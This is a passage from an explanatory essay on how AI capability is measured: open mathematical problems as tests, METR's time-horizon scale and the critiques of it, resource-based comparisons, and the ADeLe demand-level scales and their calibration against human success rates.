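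Zhai and colleagues' audit suggests where answers are hardest to check. Among the questions that failed their first review, they couldn't classify about 4% of the mathematics answers as right or wrong, compared with between two-thirds and three-quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. The figure for physics may partly reflect limited time or expertise, since Yeadon and colleagues settled most of the physics questions they reviewed. In the humanities, Zhai's team had no reliable way to settle disputes and mostly didn't try.

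### Open problems as tests

The best argument for testing AI on open problems is that a system can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist yet, so one that solves an open problem must have done something new. Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems has this advantage. By contrast, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had to remove questions that models could look up, and the public can still read the answers to those that remain.

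Even when no one has done a task, a system can borrow the ideas for it. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many things people had already toyed with but never put together. Combining them was a great achievement, but a different one from inventing them.

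Open problems are much less useful for measuring progress. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and Grigori Perelman solved one of them a few years later. If we treat the other six as a benchmark, every AI system scored zero until September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI's score rose from zero to two out of six in less than three months, after 26 years in which the score had reflected none of its progress.

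The two successes don't show which system is better either, because OpenAI's model solved one problem and Claude, with Alpöge, solved the other. Once a solution is public, later systems can learn from it, so testers can't give them the same problem under the original conditions.

Nobody can know beforehand how hard an open problem is. Testers normally estimate difficulty from the share of people or systems that succeed, which is zero for an open problem. Many mathematicians had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new theories. Even after it was proved, James Maynard of Oxford thought it was too early to say how much the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much it used existing techniques. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, since AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026 and they were presumably not all equally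 hard.

Some problems stay open because few people have worked on them, or because the work is tedious. In 1983 physicists showed that black holes form abruptly as certain theoretical universes heat up, but only if those universes are large. Physicists began a calculation for very small ones in 2003 but found it too laborious to finish. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own and found an abrupt change there too. The result is new, but the calculation went unfinished for 23 years at least partly because it took so much work. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so neglect can't explain why it stayed open. For most problems, nobody has recorded how many people tried to solve them or how hard they tried.

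Solving a problem once also doesn't establish how often a system can solve it. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours and thousands of agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. If 2,000 agents each had an independent 0.2% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. This isn't an estimate of the OpenAI agents' success rate, since they may well have shared their work, but it shows that a group can be almost certain to succeed even when each agent almost always fails. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, so their success doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

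A count such as "hundreds of problems solved" omits how many problems were attempted. Ten solutions from 12 problems would be far more impressive than ten from 5,000 of similar difficulty. To estimate a success rate, testers need to fix the list of problems in advance and report every failure, along with the computing power and human help each system received. A published collection such as Epoch AI's at least fixes the list. Success rates on it would still be hard to compare over time, because earlier systems will tend to solve the easiest problems, so the ones left for later systems will be harder.

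### Solving and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but argued that using such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding.

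The proxy worked when people solved the problems. A solution to a famous problem almost always brought new methods, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a fast supply of true-or-false verdicts will crowd out this work. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier researchers.

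Their argument resembles the objection to giving machines intelligence tests designed for people. Mathematicians who solve hard problems also understand them, but AI systems, and people who rely on them, may solve problems without understanding them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later was an example. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of it. He chose not to release Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which was more than 250,000 pages long.

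In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof spans thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. In his view, a community of mathematicians may have to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

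Nguyen is right that a proof can be valuable even if it is too long for one person to understand. But people wrote the parts of the classification, his example, so each part had at least one author who could explain it. No one has yet been able to explain all of Claude's Riemann proof.

The medallists are mainly concerned about mathematics, but their concern also matters for testing AI. A verified proof is conclusive evidence that a system, perhaps with human help, can prove that theorem, but much weaker evidence that it can explain the proof or develop a theory that others can use. One way to test those abilities would be to see whether mathematicians can learn a method from the system's explanation and apply it to a different problem. For a proof like this one, that could take months or years, and no program could mark the results.

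## Human time and cost as units of difficulty

Testers can measure a task's difficulty by timing people who can finish it, which isn't possible for open problems. METR, a non-profit research group, has built the best-known difficulty scale of this kind. It reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart in ability as GPT-2 and o1.

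A two-hour time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long the task takes a person, not by how long an AI system can work. When AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

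METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. About four people typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 9 hours, the ordinary average is 4 hours, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 9, or about 2.6 hours.

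A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### From times to a horizon

Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and passes or fails each time. METR then fits a curve for the chance P that the model completes a task that takes people a time t:

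P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β is how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. This is the item curve from item response theory, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the answers.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the predicted chance of success is 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, so the predicted chance is 23%. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one, and ln(4) / 0.6 = 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings from 2 hours.

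That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, about the same ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models. The 99% horizon in this example is 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model can also succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its original task suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

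### One axis since GPT-2

GPT-2 would score near zero on any test hard enough to be useful for a current model. METR's tasks vary so widely in how long they take humans that even weak models pass some and strong models fail some, which makes it possible to compare them all on one scale.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
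| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |

The increase from 2 seconds to 12 hours is a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

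### Where the tasks run out

METR needed new tasks because models could already do most of the old ones reliably. It had enlarged the suite once before, from 170 to 228 tasks. It reports that this raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. This is the ceiling effect again, because METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%, and it had few longer ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice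 on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

Very easy tasks can also distort horizon estimates, though less obviously. In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

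The curve fitted to a model's success rate across task lengths predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model completes 70% of 4-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve through that point reaches 50% at 10.6 hours. With a slope of 0.4, it reaches 50% at 17.4 hours. A few failures on trivial tasks can thus make a model seem better at long ones, especially when there are too few long tasks to correct the estimate.

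### Tasks that nobody finishes

A task that no baseliner finishes has no successful times to average, so it has no measured length. If four people give up after 10, 12, 15 and 20 hours, we know only that each would have needed longer. The true length might be 25 hours or 2,000. METR uses an expert's estimate for these tasks and for tasks nobody has attempted.

Experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so the scale relies most on estimates for the long tasks needed to measure the strongest models. For tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore take 4 hours or 64.

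Failed attempts also matter when other people do finish. On the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours, and two others, who would have needed 10 hours, give up. METR would record a length of 2 hours, while the geometric mean for all four people is about 4.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Discarding the failures therefore probably makes AI systems look weaker than they are.

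Longer tasks also take many hours of human work to time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so four successful attempts at a month-long task would take 668 hours. If half of all attempts failed, and the failures took as long as the successes, the total would be 1,336 hours for a single task. By comparison, all the human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' original study took 2,529 hours.

Some tasks have no measurable human completion time, even with unlimited money. Mathematicians have spent more than a century and a half on the Riemann hypothesis without resolving it, so no one can say how long it takes. A scale based on human time can extend only as far as the longest tasks that people complete, however capable AI systems become.

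### Whose two hours?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is certainly unusual, since most of the baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities and they average about five years of relevant experience. Luck also matters, because each task has only a few attempts and individual times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

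A person's familiarity with the work can matter even more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on real problems in METR's own software. If these ratios applied generally, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. METR accepts this and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

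The trend depends much less on which people are timed. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

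An error that grows with task length, however, would distort the measured growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. Witkin's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but a weaker reason to distrust the growth rate.

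### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. AI systems had an 80% success rate on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

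Those estimates used an index of general capability to predict horizons, so part of the discrepancy could be extrapolation error. But METR's own evidence also suggests that real work is harder for AI than the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. However, they improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

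OpenAI's data help explain the disagreement about speed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its AI agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. We can draw METR's curve through these figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges.

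| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far outside the data. Still, they may explain why Naam found slow growth at 80% success while horizons at 50% were rising quickly. The agents became able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figure matters more to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it.

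Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, so an average over both would describe neither very well.

Work that requires judgement is even harder to place on the scale. For its November report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon can't be read as the length of job a company can safely hand over, but the benchmark can still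 be accurate for the tasks it contains.

### How much depends on the fit

In its March note, METR also examined how much the results depend on its statistical choices. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter. Using other reasonable curves lowered these horizons by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Under the usual curve, allowing for errors in the task lengths lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by roughly another 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of this adjustment.

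The choice of tasks had at least as much effect. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers, and suspected that the drop showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

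*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar weakness at shorter task lengths. The original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at other software work.

METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve may become shallower and the 80% horizon may fall. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

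A tenfold error seems unlikely if the 80% horizon means the length at which a model completes 80% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for varying difficulty, and its curves for the strongest systems nearly coincide with METR's. METR's experiments with other curves mostly raised the 80% horizon. But this disagreement shows that the 80% figures are less certain than a single line on a chart suggests.

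### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Every tenfold increase in human time has the same height on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each tenfold increase also corresponds to the same increase in difficulty. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, then compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

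Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to estimate. If tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally difficult, a small change in a model's results can change its estimated horizon a lot. This may help explain why the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed its task suite.

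Nguyen and Fithian found that their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used. They don't dispute that the published horizons grew exponentially. When they rescaled their estimates of the systems' underlying ability, the estimates matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They think METR may have measured ability well but given it a slightly misleading label in minutes and hours.

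Their finding also makes the chart harder to use for forecasting. If difficulty rises more slowly with human time beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons would rise sharply even if the systems improved no faster. Difficulty could also rise faster, in which case horizons would seem to stall. Finding out which is right requires longer tasks, which are the hardest to time.

### What a doubling means

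Human time can grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so a system with a four-hour horizon would not be twice as able as one with a two-hour horizon, even if human time tracked difficulty perfectly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each additional disc roughly doubles the number of moves. At one move per second, 10 discs take 17 minutes, 11 take 34 minutes and 12 take 68 minutes.

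Each disc added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and so the time a person takes to solve it. A machine that learned to handle one more disc every seven months would therefore double its time horizon every seven months. Its progress would be linear when measured in discs and exponential when measured in human time. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows that the machine's ability doubled.

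METR's curve has the same property. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 50% of two-hour tasks. If its horizon doubles to four hours, it completes 65% of them, and at eight hours, 77%. Each doubling adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds of success, so when the horizon grows exponentially, ability grows linearly on the curve's scale.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that AI progress is only linear. The logarithm of the odds is a convenient unit, but equal steps on it may not be equal steps in ability.

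Measuring difficulty in hours is still useful in practice. Employers pay for time, and a system that can do a week's work without help has uses that one limited to an hour's work doesn't. A doubling in task length may be what matters for judging which jobs AI can take over, if the tasks resemble those jobs.

### Comparing resources

Measuring an AI system's time horizon requires tasks long enough for the system to fail. Once a system succeeds on nearly everything that people can finish, testers can still compare the cost of getting the same result from people and from machines. Suppose a problem costs $1,000 for an expert to solve and $200 for an AI system. The expert costs five times as much. If the system's successor can solve it for $20, the ratio rises to 50, although both systems would get a perfect score on a pass-or-fail test.

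In July 2026, METR introduced an "expenditure horizon", which compares the resources that people and AI systems use. A comparison in money can include wages, computing and failed attempts, but prices can change without any change in ability. If the cost of computing halves, the ratio of human cost to computing cost doubles even though the system is no better at the problem.

*TasteVal*, the test of skill in choosing AI experiments, avoids this by measuring the computing power that the experiments use. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among the 24 experts. If the best human attempt needed 1,000 hours on a given chip, a system with this advantage would need about 435. The ratio isn't capped at the human level, so a later system that needed 100 hours would score 10.

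If a better expert had reached the same result with 600 hours, the advantage would have been only about 1.4. The ratio also covers only one resource. A researcher may save computing power by running fewer experiments and spending more time thinking, but the ratio doesn't include that extra time.

Comparing the resources that people and AI systems use also requires a result that both can reach. For software and experiments, testers can often choose a target that people have already met and measure the resources a system needs to meet it. They can't do this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. We could add up what Alpöge and Claude spent on it, but nobody knows how much mathematicians would have needed to prove it without AI, or whether any amount would have been enough.

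## How rare success is among people as a unit of difficulty

One way to measure a task's difficulty is to estimate how many people would succeed at it. On this scale, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is harder than a question that one in ten can answer, however long either takes. Human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks that most people couldn't do in any amount of time. For example, a chemist may answer a GPQA question in minutes, while skilled people outside the field mostly fail after half an hour of searching the web.

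*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the most developed system of this kind. It gives each item a demand level, from 0 (no demand) to an open-ended "5+", on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover the volume of work and how unusual the item is.

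### One success among 10^l people

The researchers wanted a given level to mean the same rarity of success on every scale. They set an item's level at the lowest number l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers correctly. The 2025 text has "highest" where it needs "lowest", since any larger group would also meet the condition. Zhou and colleagues avoid this error in the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, where they describe a sample of 10^l humans with "more than 95% chance of at least one being correct".

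The rule sets a minimum success rate for each level. If a share p of people can answer an item, everyone in a random group of n people fails with probability (1 − p)^n, which the rule requires to be at most 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to exp(−np), so np must be at least −ln(0.05), or about 3. With n = 10^l, the minimum success rate at level l is about 3 × 10^(−l). The approximation is rough for level 1 and fails for level 0, so the table uses the exact formula. The last column assumes a world population of eight billion.

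| Level | Group size | Lowest success rate | People who could succeed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 7.6 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 2.1 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 240 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 240,000 |

An item at level 3 thus has a success rate between 0.3% and 3%, with a midpoint of about 1% on a logarithmic scale. This agrees with the same paper's looser rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l.

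One question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives a formula that links the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and the student must work out his walking speed. Romero and colleagues report that 19% of the students solved it. If the same share of all people could, a group of ten would include a solver 88% of the time (1 − 0.81^10), which is too low for level 1. A group of 100 would almost certainly include one, so the question is at level 2.

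Suppose only one person in 2,000 can solve another problem. A group of 1,000 would include a solver 39% of the time and a group of 10,000 would do so 99% of the time, so this problem is at level 4. Whole levels are a coarse measure of difficulty. Two levels nominally stand for a factor of 100, but success on this problem is 380 times rarer than on the PISA question.

### Ratings instead of head counts

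The researchers wrote a rubric for each of ADeLe's scales, describing every level and giving three examples of it, and had the language model GPT-4o compare each item with the rubrics. Nobody gave the items to groups of 100,000 people. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis of the system's results, quotes some of the rubrics' examples. For spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is at level 0, picturing where a ball will land in a mild wind is at level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is at level 5.

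On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues judged that success gets about ten times rarer with each stage, based on how many people reach it and how specialised the subjects become. They then applied the same factor to everything else.

GPT-4o made 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when their ratings scatter as widely as random ones. Agreement among the researchers averaged 0.83 before the discussions, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. On a six-level scale, 0.83 corresponds to a typical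 spread of about 0.7 of a level, or a factor of five in rarity.

This check shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the people who wrote them do. It doesn't test whether only about one person in a thousand can solve a level 4 item, and one of the paper's own examples suggests that many more can. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. But most children pass the test by about the age of five, so it would be level 1 at most if levels were set by how many people can pass.

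### Bulk and guessing

A scale based only on how many people succeed would also rate items as harder just because they are longer. Suppose everyone gets a simple sum right 95% of the time and makes mistakes at random. One such sum is at level 0. If an item requires ten correct sums, the success rate drops to 60% and the item moves to level 1. With a hundred sums, the rate is 0.6% and the item is at level 3, although none of the sums has become harder.

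Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and consider it a common trick for making benchmarks harder. In ADeLe, an item with ten sums has the same level for quantitative reasoning as an item with one, but a higher level for volume. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Above the lowest levels, each level represents ten times as much time as the one before, and level 5 begins at 16 hours.

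If ten separate sums take as long as a ten-step calculation in which each step depends on the last, the volume scale rates them the same. Only the ten-step calculation counts as a longer task in METR's sense. The reasoning scales must capture the difference, and they can do so only if the rubric mentions it and GPT-4o detects it.

Guessing makes success look too common. On a question with four options, a quarter of people would be right if everyone guessed blindly, and a group of 100 guessers would almost certainly include a correct answer. If levels were set by counting the people who succeed, no four-option question could be above level 2, even if it were about an unsolved problem. ADeLe therefore has a nineteenth rating for the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% with four options. Raters can then judge the reasoning an item requires as if nobody could guess.

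On the scale for unusual items, GPT-4o also rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. This matters mainly for machines, because a model may have memorized the answer to a famous puzzle that appeared many times in its training data.

### From levels to abilities

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers calculate its share of right answers at each level and fit a falling logistic curve to those shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 should fail about half the items at level 4.

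Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the algebra. To limit this, the researchers count an item towards a scale only if its level is no higher on any other scale. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items and gave an ability of 4.3.

The method has an advantage over a percentage score because its result doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. The Llama model answered 62% of those 3,785 items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower its score to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. The result also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, as it would if they had estimated difficulty from the models' answers.

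Across 15 models, the knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantitative reasoning, and also at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested this last ability. A single overall percentage would not have shown these differences.

*Tracking AI progress* points out that separating the scales in this way doesn't fully work. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question at level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science because it lacks the science. The failure still counts against its mathematics ability, and the question doesn't count towards its natural science ability. A question at level 5 on every scale also counts the same as one at level 5 on a single scale, though the first is surely harder.

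### Predicting results on new benchmarks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to make this prediction from an item's 19 ratings. They scored each forest by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen item the model got right a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

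The hardest test was predicting results on benchmarks left out of the training entirely. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The baseline was a language model trained to predict success directly from the text of the question.

| Information used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except volume, unusualness and guessing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
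| Only volume, unusualness and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks is useful, though far from reliable for any single question. The predictions were worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1 (0.71), than for GPT-4o (0.83). o1 answered 84% of the benchmark items correctly, and Zhou and colleagues think its predictions were worse largely because too few items were hard enough to challenge it.

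The third row is uncomfortable for benchmark designers because we can predict a good deal about a model's results from how long, familiar and easy to guess the items are, without knowing anything about the reasoning they require.

These predictions support the order of the levels but not the distances between them. A random forest works by splitting items into groups, such as those above and below level 3. If we relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the forest could make the same splits and predictions. Researchers need results from people to find out whether each level makes success ten times rarer.

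### Calibrating the levels to the world population

Romero and colleagues looked for such results in five sources and kept only the questions that work as plain text. PISA and TIMSS test schoolchildren in dozens of countries. ICAR is a free reasoning test whose original sample of 97,000 people was mostly students, about three-quarters of them in the United States. UK Biobank contributed 13 questions that more than 168,000 British adults had two minutes to answer, and ReliabilityBench 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States.

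None of these groups resembles the world's population, so the researchers used five language models to estimate worldwide success rates. For the walking-speed question, they gave a model the text, the 19% success rate and a description of the students. They asked it to estimate what percentage of all living people would solve the question under similar exam conditions, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

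Such an estimate can't be checked directly, because there are no results for the whole world. Romero and colleagues therefore tested the method on an easier problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or test-takers from one country, and had it estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average, roughly half the 6.8-point error from assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

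On TIMSS, the models' errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.16, compared with 0.129 for the simple assumption. Three of the five models did worse than the assumption, and the other two barely did better. The models' estimates tracked question difficulty moderately well in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. In another group, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the estimates were almost unrelated to the actual results.

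Extrapolating to the whole world is harder, and the models' estimates varied widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the students' results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' differed by 43 to 45.

Even the small ICAR error would be serious at the higher levels. Three percentage points hardly matter if half of all people can answer a question, but if the true rate is 3%, the same error could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. At level 5, where the true rate may be 0.003%, an overestimate of three points would make success look about a thousand times more common than it is, a mistake of three levels. Romero and colleagues' test therefore supports the method for fairly easy questions but provides little evidence about rare abilities.

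### Are the steps equal?

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated success rates with the levels a language model had assigned to the questions. For each group of scales, they fitted a straight line to the average difficulty at each level. The line gives a base, which is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Zhou and colleagues had assumed a base of 10 throughout.

| Scale | Fitted base | Drop in success from level 1 to level 5 |
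|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 90,000-fold |
| *Assumed for all scales* | *10* | *10,000-fold* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 2,000-fold |
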